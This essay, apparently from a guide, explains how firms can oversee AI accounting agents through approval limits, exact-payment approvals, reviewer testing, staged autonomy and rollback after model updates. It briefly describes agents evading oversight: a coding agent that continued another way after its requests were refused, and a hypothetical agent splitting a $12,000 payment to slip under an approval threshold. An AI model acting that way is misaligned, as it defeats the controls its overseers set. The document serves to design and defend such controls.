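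If they still disagree, the limit's owner decides. This is the person responsible for that kind of transaction under the delegation of authority. Splitting the difference at $6,000 would produce a limit that neither of them has a reason for. Until the owner decides, the stricter limit should apply.

### Who may change a limit?

One simple rule is that anyone may tighten a limit but only its owner may loosen it. If a clerk notices that a supplier has started sending every invoice twice, the clerk can switch that supplier to *ask* immediately, because an unnecessary review does far less harm than a missed duplicate.

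The rule also guards against permissions loosening over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and found that clicking "always allow" keeps widening what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. A clerk in a hurry at month-end could give an accounting agent a permission that lasts for years.

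The main objection is that limits would only get tighter. Anyone who has had a bad experience can add a restriction, and the owner may never remove it. Wang and colleagues describe closed defaults as safe but obstructive. Staff who must approve hundreds of harmless invoices may also stop reading them.

Tightening a limit isn't always safe, either. Holding a payroll tax payment can lead to a penalty. And if the new approval requests go to the clerk who tightened the limit, that clerk can then delay a supplier's payment or demand a favor for releasing it.

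The rule is still worth adopting with some changes. Whoever tightens a limit should record a reason, and someone else should handle the resulting approvals. The owner should have two weeks to confirm or reverse the change, after which the decision passes to the finance chief. Payments with a legal deadline should be an exception, so a clerk worried about one should call the owner instead of blocking it.

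## What makes an approval a real check?

An *ask* rule protects a firm only if somebody examines the payment after the agent stops. If the controller approves everything without reading it, the rule delays every bill without catching any problems.

In 2013 the PCAOB issued a practice alert about common failings in audits of internal control, including how auditors test managers' reviews. According to a summary of the alert by the Center for Audit Quality, checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors look instead at what information the reviewer used, how the reviewer investigated any differences, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to do so.

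### From proposal to release

Suppose Firm A's agent is about to pay a $12,000 bill from the box supplier, and the controller must approve any payment above $10,000. The agent submits a proposal that lists the payee, bank account, amount, invoice and the rule that stopped the payment. Software then sends the proposal to someone, normally the controller, who is authorized to approve $12,000 and who neither ordered the goods nor entered the bill. The firm also needs a deputy with a separate login, because otherwise the controller may lend someone a password before going on holiday.

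The approver should see the invoice, the purchase order and the record of goods received as well as the agent's explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may contain unsupported claims. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too heavily on AI, but they reduce that overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Firm A should therefore put the invoice price next to the order price and make rejecting a payment as quick as approving it.

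A rejection needs to specify what it covers. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, an accounting agent that can't pay a $12,000 invoice might propose two payments of $6,000, each below the controller's approval threshold. The controller should be able to reject either a single attempt or any payment of the invoice, and the payment software should enforce that choice.

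An approval should cover one exact payment. When the controller approves a payment, software can convert the payee, bank account, amount, currency and invoice into a short code, called a hash, which changes if any of them changes. The software recalculates the hash just before releasing the money. If someone has altered the bank details since the approval, the hashes won't match and the controller has to decide again.

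The approval should also work only once and expire after a few days, because the supplier's status may change. If the connection to the bank fails during the payment, the software must check whether the payment went through before trying again. Otherwise the supplier could be paid twice, for a total of $24,000.

The system should record who approved the payment and when, which documents they opened, which version of the rule applied, and whether the money arrived.

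### A $3,800 invoice and a $50,000 proposal

*Provable Authority* describes a similar process in its Acme example, where Jane delegates some payments to an agent. ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products, proposed the protocol, and the paper reports no field test.

Jane, the finance director, can approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. The agent can pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

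When an established supplier sends a $3,800 invoice, the agent prepares the payment. Software confirms that the supplier, the amount and the month's total are all within the limits. It then reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance, issues a permit for this one payment and releases the money without anyone looking at it first.

Later, with $5,000 of its monthly allowance left, the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at the same moment. If the software checked both against the same balance, both would go through and the agent would exceed its limit by $3,000. Instead, the software reserves money for one payment before it considers the other, so only one succeeds.

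When the agent proposes the $50,000 payment to a new supplier, the software requires evidence about the supplier and its bank account, and both Jane and the second approver must approve the same hash.

The agent's limits don't rise after the $50,000 payment, because the two people authorized it. They judged one supplier, one account and one amount with the evidence in front of them. The agent's own limit applies to payments that nobody reviews in advance, and Acme learns very little from this approval about how often the agent would get those wrong. If approvals did raise the limit, a fraudster who got one large false invoice past Jane could have the next one paid without her review.

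ChainIT acknowledges that the design can't stop an authorized person from being deceived about an invoice. The record can prove who approved a specific payment, but not whether that person considered it before approving.

### The arithmetic of attention

Careful review takes time. If Firm A receives 2,000 invoices a month, the hours needed depend on how many a person reviews and how long each review takes.

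| Time per invoice | All 2,000 invoices | 15% of them (300) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 minutes | 67 hours | 10 hours |
| 6 minutes | 200 hours | 30 hours |

Suppose the controller has ten hours a month to review 2,000 invoices, and the agent gets ten of them wrong. Suppose also that an 18-second glance catches 10% of errors and a two-minute review catches 60%. If the controller glances at every invoice, the firm catches one error. If the firm's rules send the controller only the 300 riskiest invoices, and those include seven of the ten errors, two-minute reviews catch about four in the same ten hours.

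The rules don't have to be that good. Even 300 invoices chosen at random would contain one or two of the errors, and spending two minutes on each would catch about as many as glancing at all 2,000.

The break-even error rate shows whether the other 1,700 invoices are worth reviewing too. At $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. An unreviewed duplicate of the boxes invoice costs Firm A $1,610 on average, so a review that catches 60% of errors pays for itself above an error rate of about 0.21%. The error rate is 2.3% for the controller's 300 invoices and 0.18% for the other 1,700. Reviewing the 1,700 as well would cost $3,400 and save about $2,900.

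These catch rates are invented, and a firm has to measure its own. Firm B's treasurer could review the year's forty or so invoices in about four hours, at six minutes each. The charity's problem is more likely to be that its treasurer isn't sure what to look for.

### When approving becomes a habit

The best figures on how people handle repeated approval requests come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

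A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If seven of the controller's 300 invoices are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 293, or almost 98% of the total.

A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

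The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a controller does. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline during a session is a warning for accounting, because a controller who leaves 300 requests until the last afternoon of the month will handle most of them after the fiftieth. Reviewing fifteen each working day would be safer.

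People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably requests for a different approach, but they suggest that people had read the plan. An accounting agent could likewise ask once how to code a new supplier's bills, instead of asking about each bill.

Some software practitioners approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey. In the survey, 107 people answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to finish a job said, "I'm not going to read anything." Accounts staff face similar time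 pressure at month-end.

Of those surveyed, 77% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain wider access. This supports keeping harmless requests out of the approval queue so that the remaining ones stand out.

### Do accountants do better?

Accountants have professional training and more at stake, but they also defer to software. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and studied hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software. Accountants tended to follow the software's suggested category even when the transaction was uncertain, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

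*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes findings that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence fell, while junior staff more often accepted its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. A firm's most junior clerk may therefore be the worst choice to review low-confidence items, though many firms would naturally give that clerk whatever the agent leaves unresolved.

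In an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby, a data test turned up a warning sign of fraud. Among auditors who had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took it to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The abstract published by North Carolina State University suggests that people feel less ownership of a test that someone else built. A person who reviews an agent's work has inherited all of it, so it may help to have the controller choose some of the warning signs that the software checks for.

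Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, also found that auditors who relied on automated tools were less skeptical, because they used the tools' cues instead of looking for information themselves.

Not every study has found that people over-rely on automation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Some auditors trust AI too little. Gies College of Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good AI-based advice.

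Expertise on a familiar task is still not enough to make an approval a real check. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reading a mammogram is harder than comparing an invoice with an order, so accountants may be better at rejecting wrong suggestions when making simple comparisons. But they might do no better than the radiologists when judging, for example, whether a cost is a repair or an improvement.

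### Before posting, in batches or afterwards

A firm can also save attention by choosing when people review the agent's work.

| Timing | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | stops an error before it takes effect | delays work and produces the most requests | unusual postings, new suppliers, large payments |
| In batches | shows related items side by side | one click can approve dozens of items | drafts and routine payment runs |
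| After posting | doesn't hold up the work | errors stay in the books until someone looks | routine postings in an open month |

An agent can create drafts without approval. A bookkeeper can then review the day's drafts together before any of them posts, and sorting them by supplier or account makes unusual ones easier to spot.

Reviewers can usually check routine postings afterward, as long as they do so before the month closes. If the agent posts 100 invoices a day and misreads a supplier's numbering, a daily review leaves at most 100 entries to check, while a weekly review could leave up to 500. Postings to sensitive accounts, such as legal settlements, should wait for approval.

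Payments should normally wait for approval because the money may not come back. Approving payments in batches can work well because a duplicate appears in the same list as the original. The approver must be able to remove one payment without rejecting the rest, and *Provable Authority* requires a batch approval to refer to each exact payment. If the bank details for one payment change afterwards, that payment loses its approval. Any small payments that a firm allows without prior approval need the cumulative cap described earlier and a later review.

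The same caution applies to orders that are expensive to reverse. In Accounting Today's *Humans*, Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino recalls a medical client whose purchasing software confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases. A manual review caught the mistake, but a review after delivery would have been too late to stop the order.

When an agent's later steps depend on earlier ones, the firm should require approval early. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's intermediate steps instead of only the final result, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. At Firm A, someone should approve a new supplier's record before the agent codes its invoices and prepares a payment, because a fake supplier's invoices look routine at those later steps.

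### One click, two uses

Some systems learn from approvals and may stop requesting approval for similar payments after one is approved. A controller who knows this might reject a good payment just to keep reviewing others like it.

Careless review makes an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose 2% of an agent's requests are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors rejects 1.6% of requests, but one who catches 10% rejects only 0.2%. Software that grants autonomy according to the approval rate will therefore grant it fastest to agents with the least careful reviewers.

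Automated checkers can misread approvals too. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its checker had missed and found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Approval of a similar action earlier in the session could be enough to cause this error.

The simplest protection is to leave an "always allow" button off the approval screen and have the owner of the limit consider any wider permission separately. Three other measures help show how reliable approvals are as a check.

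The controller should give a short reason for each rejection, such as "duplicate" or "wrong entity", so that the agent can correct the error. Approvals need a reason only when they override a warning. If the bank details have changed, for example, the controller might record the phone number used to confirm them. If all 300 invoices required a reason, the controller would probably just write "OK" on each one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cautions that mandatory verification can become a formality, and can even make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

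The firm can test a reviewer by planting false invoices in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The invoices should have different faults, such as a duplicate, a changed bank account and a missing receipt. The payment software must block them even if the reviewer approves them, and the firm must keep them out of the ledger and any data the agent learns from. Anthropic's test was similarly safe because it changed only the text that testers saw and never ran the dangerous command.

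If the controller catches 12 of 20 invoices with planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The catch rate also helps to estimate how many errors the agent makes. If the controller finds errors in six real invoices over the same period, the queue probably contained about ten real errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

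Staff should know that the firm runs such tests, even if they don't know when. Secret tests that end in a reprimand would teach people to reject anything doubtful, and suppliers would wait longer for their money. If results are poor, the firm should first shorten the queue or improve the screen.

A second person can review a sample of the same invoices without seeing the first person's decisions. Ideally, the second reviewer also reaches their own answer before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI.

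Suppose that over a year two people each review the same 600 invoices. One finds eight errors, the other finds nine, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the nine errors the second found, a catch rate of about two-thirds. If eight errors are two-thirds of the total, there were about 12. The two lists contain 11 different errors, so there was probably one that both people missed. The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers will tend to spot the obvious errors and overlook the subtle ones.

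## When should an agent be given more or less freedom?

Firm A's reviews also show how often its agent is wrong, so after a while the firm can decide whether it still needs all of them. It should decide this separately for each kind of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific computing that work this way. They can read data and edit a user's own files without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. The developers would let the agents resubmit repaired jobs unattended only after seeing evidence that they can do it reliably without human correction.

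### Four stages for one kind of action

For Firm A, one kind of action might be posting invoices from known suppliers, such as the $3,800 invoice for boxes.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest | proposes an account | enter every invoice themselves | none |
| 2. Draft | prepares the whole entry | approve each draft before it posts | suggestions that match the clerks' own entries, including at month-end |
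| 3. Post, with full review | posts the entry | check every posting by the next day | few errors in the drafts, and a reversal procedure that the firm has tested |
| 4. Post, with sampling | posts the entry | check a random sample and anything the software flags | enough checked cases to show that the error rate is below break-even |

At stage 1, clerks should choose an account before they see the agent's suggestion. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) also advises firms to set the passing standard before the results arrive, because deadline pressure will otherwise change it. An agent that makes a new kind of error should fail, whatever its overall score.

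The break-even rate matters most at stage 4, where Firm A first leaves some invoices unreviewed. At stage 3, someone still checks every posting within a day, which suits routine entries in an open month but not most payments.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes similar stages for AI agents in professional work. To move up a stage, an agent needs a person's recorded authorization and a correction rate that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Read literally, the last condition would hold back an agent that never made a mistake, because its rate could not fall. Firm A can leave that condition out.

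Some actions should never move past stage 2. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. EY's *How CAOs are defining the new model for human/agent workforces* describes the firm's poll of finance executives from some of the largest US companies. The executives largely agreed that agents could record standard period-end entries and that people should approve material and judgmental ones, but they disagreed about much of the work in between.

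### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, and its errors are independent. The chance that *n* checked invoices contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

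*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Firm A's break-even error rate is 0.466%, so it needs 3 / 0.00466, or about 640, error-free cases to bring the bound down to that rate. Firm B's break-even rate is 0.244%, so it needs about 1,230.

Firm A handles 2,000 invoices a month, so it could check 640 in about ten days, though it should wait for at least one month-end. Firm B, a charity with only 40 invoices a year, would need 31 years. Reviewing every invoice costs it just $240 a year, so it can reasonably stay at stage 2.

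Errors in the sample raise the bound.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases Firm A needs | Cases Firm B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 640 | 1,230 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1,020 | 1,940 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1,350 | 2,580 |

If one of Firm A's 640 invoices is wrong, the observed error rate is only 0.16%, but the bound rises from 0.47% to 0.74%. Starting a new count in the hope of a clean run would weaken the test. An agent whose true error rate is exactly at break-even has a 5% chance of passing each count, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten counts. Even a single planned extension to 1,020 cases raises its chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

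The rule can also keep good agents under review. An agent that errs on 0.3% of invoices should run unattended at Firm A, but it has only a 15% chance of getting 640 in a row right. Keeping it under review costs Firm A about $2,100 more per thousand invoices than the reviews save. A firm that finds this too expensive could use an 80% bound, which is 1.6/*n* and needs about 350 clean cases.

### What a clean record can miss

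Only invoices that the agent would have posted unattended should count. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) similarly has experts check the answers that a rule would release. Overall accuracy can be a poor substitute. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on audits of patient records. Two were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own, but to reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. The second system's confidence was probably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

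Errors may also cluster by supplier. Suppose Firm A's 640 invoices come from 64 suppliers, ten from each, and errors on the same supplier's invoices have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for the nine AI judges, the invoices count as only about 640 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 229, independent cases, which raises the bound from 0.47% to 1.3%. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* tells auditors to enlarge a sample by 20% if they draw it in two stages, such as suppliers first and then invoices. Firm A would need almost three times as many invoices to bring the bound back to 0.47%.

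Reviewers miss errors too. If they catch 80%, Firm A has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises the required number of clean cases to about 800. If they only glance at each invoice and catch 10%, it needs 6,400. The same problem arises in drug trials, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. Firm A can use the planted invoices described earlier to measure its reviewers' catch rate.

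Finally, a sample may contain none of the cases that could cost the most. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, there is a 53% chance that a sample of 640 includes none. Waiting for more invoices is a slow way to learn how the agent handles fraud, so Firm A should test it on a separate set of false, unusual and very large invoices.

### When to move back a stage

At stage 4, Firm A might check a random 200 postings a month and return the agent to stage 3 if two or more are wrong. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would be returned after less than 2% of these checks, while one whose rate had risen to 2% would be returned after about 91% of them. If one wrong posting were enough, the agent would keep moving back and forth between stages. However, some errors, such as a payment to an unverified bank account, should trigger a return the first time they occur.

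A firm can also use the agent's confidence to choose which decisions to check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives a method that keeps the share of decisions that are both wrong and unaudited below a target. The method doesn't assume that errors are independent, and its guarantee holds even if someone, such as a fraudster, adapts to past audits. But the guarantee becomes exact only over a long run of decisions, which Firm B doesn't have, and the method counts errors without weighting them by dollar amount.

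Certain events should move the agent back before any errors appear.

| Event | What the old evidence no longer covers | What Firm A does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | the agent's error rate and confidence threshold | returns all its postings to drafts until it passes a new test |
| Changed instructions or tools | the actions they affect | returns those actions to drafts |
| New entity or supplier type | the new invoices | starts them at stage 1 and leaves the rest alone |
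| Revised policy | cases that reviewers judged under the old policy | returns the affected accounts to drafts and rechecks the old cases |
| Acquisition | the acquired firm's suppliers, accounts and later checks | starts the acquired firm's books at stage 1 |
| Fraud alert | the assumption that the error rate is stable | requires approval for similar invoices and payments until it has investigated |

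Uniqus Consultech adds two less visible causes. A data feed can change while the model stays the same, and reviewers' corrections can alter what the agent does next, as they do in Xero. The firm should decide which corrections can take effect automatically.

### Why a model update voids part of the evidence

Under the PCAOB's standard AS 2201, an auditor can rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if, among other conditions, the control has not changed since that test. If a vendor replaces the model, the earlier test was done on different software. According to the standard, a control can also stop working when its data changes, for example if it was designed for positive amounts and credits start to appear.

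A better model can still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions each solved 121 to 296 tasks, and their replacements each failed 17 to 40 of those. No single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted the failures. These were small open-weight models, and commercial agents may regress less often, but a firm's old confidence threshold may still miss new mistakes.

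Firm A can still use its 640 old invoices, which have already been checked, to test the new version in a copy of the ledger. If the new version gets them all right, the firm recovers much of its evidence in an afternoon. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions choose different outcomes, such as posting an invoice or asking a person. If they differ on 12 of the 640, someone should review those 12. The measure misses invoices that both versions post but code to different accounts, so Firm A also has to compare the entries.

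An agent can do well on the old invoices because someone has adjusted its instructions to suit them. Uniqus Consultech therefore recommends keeping a separate set of cases that the developers never see. Firm A should also review live postings for a few weeks, since suppliers and invoices change.

Some changes come without notice. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code written by a model passed every check one day and failed one the next, although the model's version had not changed. Randomness could explain this, but a short weekly test on the same invoices would help a firm notice a lasting change.

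*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model provider releases a new version, until the agent passes a new validation. This is safe but stricter than Firm A needs, because drafts can't affect the ledger without approval. If the vendor lets customers stay on the old version for a while, the agent can keep posting with it while Firm A tests the new one.

Restoring an old version can also be quick. In one of COSO's examples, a vendor's update made software worse at reading scanned contracts, and the legal team went back to the old version within 24 hours. But the team found the problem through quarterly monitoring, so it might have gone unnoticed for up to three months.

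### Who signs, and what the auditor sees

Since only a limit's owner may loosen it, the owner should sign every move to a later stage. A second person, who doesn't configure the agent, should check the count of clean cases. At Firm B, the treasurer could collect the evidence and the chair could sign. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent to request more authority but not to decide whether its own evidence is good enough. Moves to an earlier stage should happen automatically, since a faulty agent would keep posting entries while waiting for a signature. *Soei* (2026) proposes the same for coding agents when a measure such as their rate of unverified claims worsens after an update.

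*Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) asks firms to put their controls for month-end agents in a one-page memo. The memo lists each agent and its owner, the evidence the agent must leave, who signs off its work, what outside assurance the vendor provides, and the results that would lead the firm to stop using it. It also names the person who may switch the agent off. The controller signs and dates the memo, and the auditors get a copy before they ask for one. Many firms probably have nothing like this yet. In a KPMG survey that Fulmore cites, 75% of senior finance leaders reported active use of AI in finance, but only 42% said their organizations were fully ready for assurance.

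For each promotion, Firm A should record the kind of action, any cap, the version of the model and instructions, how it chose the cases, how many errors it found and how good its reviewers were. For each posting, it should keep the inputs, the tools the agent used, the results of any checks and the approvals. Auditors must be able to understand these records without access to the agent, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old model by the time they ask.

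Listed companies need to time model updates carefully. If a model is integral to an important control, Uniqus Consultech treats the versions before and after an update as separate controls, and the new one must run long enough for someone to test it. Firm A should therefore avoid switching models just before its year-end.

### Reversing unattended postings

Restoring an old model doesn't correct what the new one has already posted. Suppose Firm A's agent gets a new version on the 10th of the month, nobody returns it to drafts, and on the 14th a clerk finds a duplicate of the boxes invoice. The firm should then:

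1. Stop the agent from posting and hold any payments that depend on its entries.
2. Use the log to list everything the new version posted, say 180 invoices.
3. Check all 180, since a sample could miss some of the duplicates. Suppose nine are duplicates, each for $3,800.
4. Post a reversing entry for each duplicate, with a reference to the original. Each reversal lowers both packaging costs and the amount owed to suppliers by $3,800.
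5. Recover any money already paid. If two of the nine have gone out, the ledger now shows that the supplier owes Firm A $7,600, and a clerk has to ask for it.
6. Correct any tax return or report that used the wrong figures.

Ordinary software can prepare the nine reversals, but a person should approve them, because reversing a genuine invoice would leave it unpaid. If the month has closed, the controller also has to judge whether the errors are material in total.

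COSO recommends logging each problem, its cause, the correction and the results of follow-up tests. It also suggests tracking how often people reverse or override automated postings. A rise in reversals may be the first sign that the agent has become less accurate, though it could also mean reviewers have become more careful.

### The case against gradual widening

The main objection to giving an agent more freedom based on its record is that a good record on routine items is weak evidence that it will handle unusual ones well. An agent could post 640 invoices for boxes correctly and then misread its first legal settlement. A fraudster could also send thirty small, genuine invoices to become a known supplier before sending a false one.

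This is a good argument against giving an agent more freedom in all its work at once. It is weaker if Firm A extends freedom separately for each kind of action, because success with boxes then gives the agent no extra freedom with settlements. The cumulative caps described earlier limit how much the patient fraudster can take, but they don't stop the first false invoice.

The drawback is that each kind of action needs its own evidence. Twelve kinds would take about 7,700 clean cases, and one with only fifty invoices a year would need almost 13 years to reach 640. But rare cases, where a clean record is least informative, are also the cheapest to keep reviewing. Reviewing those fifty invoices costs only $300 a year, so Firm A can leave them with people indefinitely.

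People may still lose the skill to review the agent's work. Some executives in EY's discussion feared that accountants would no longer develop judgment if entry-level work disappeared, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Firm A could have its clerks code fifty of the month's 200 sampled invoices themselves before seeing the agent's entries. This would also give the firm a more independent check on the agent.
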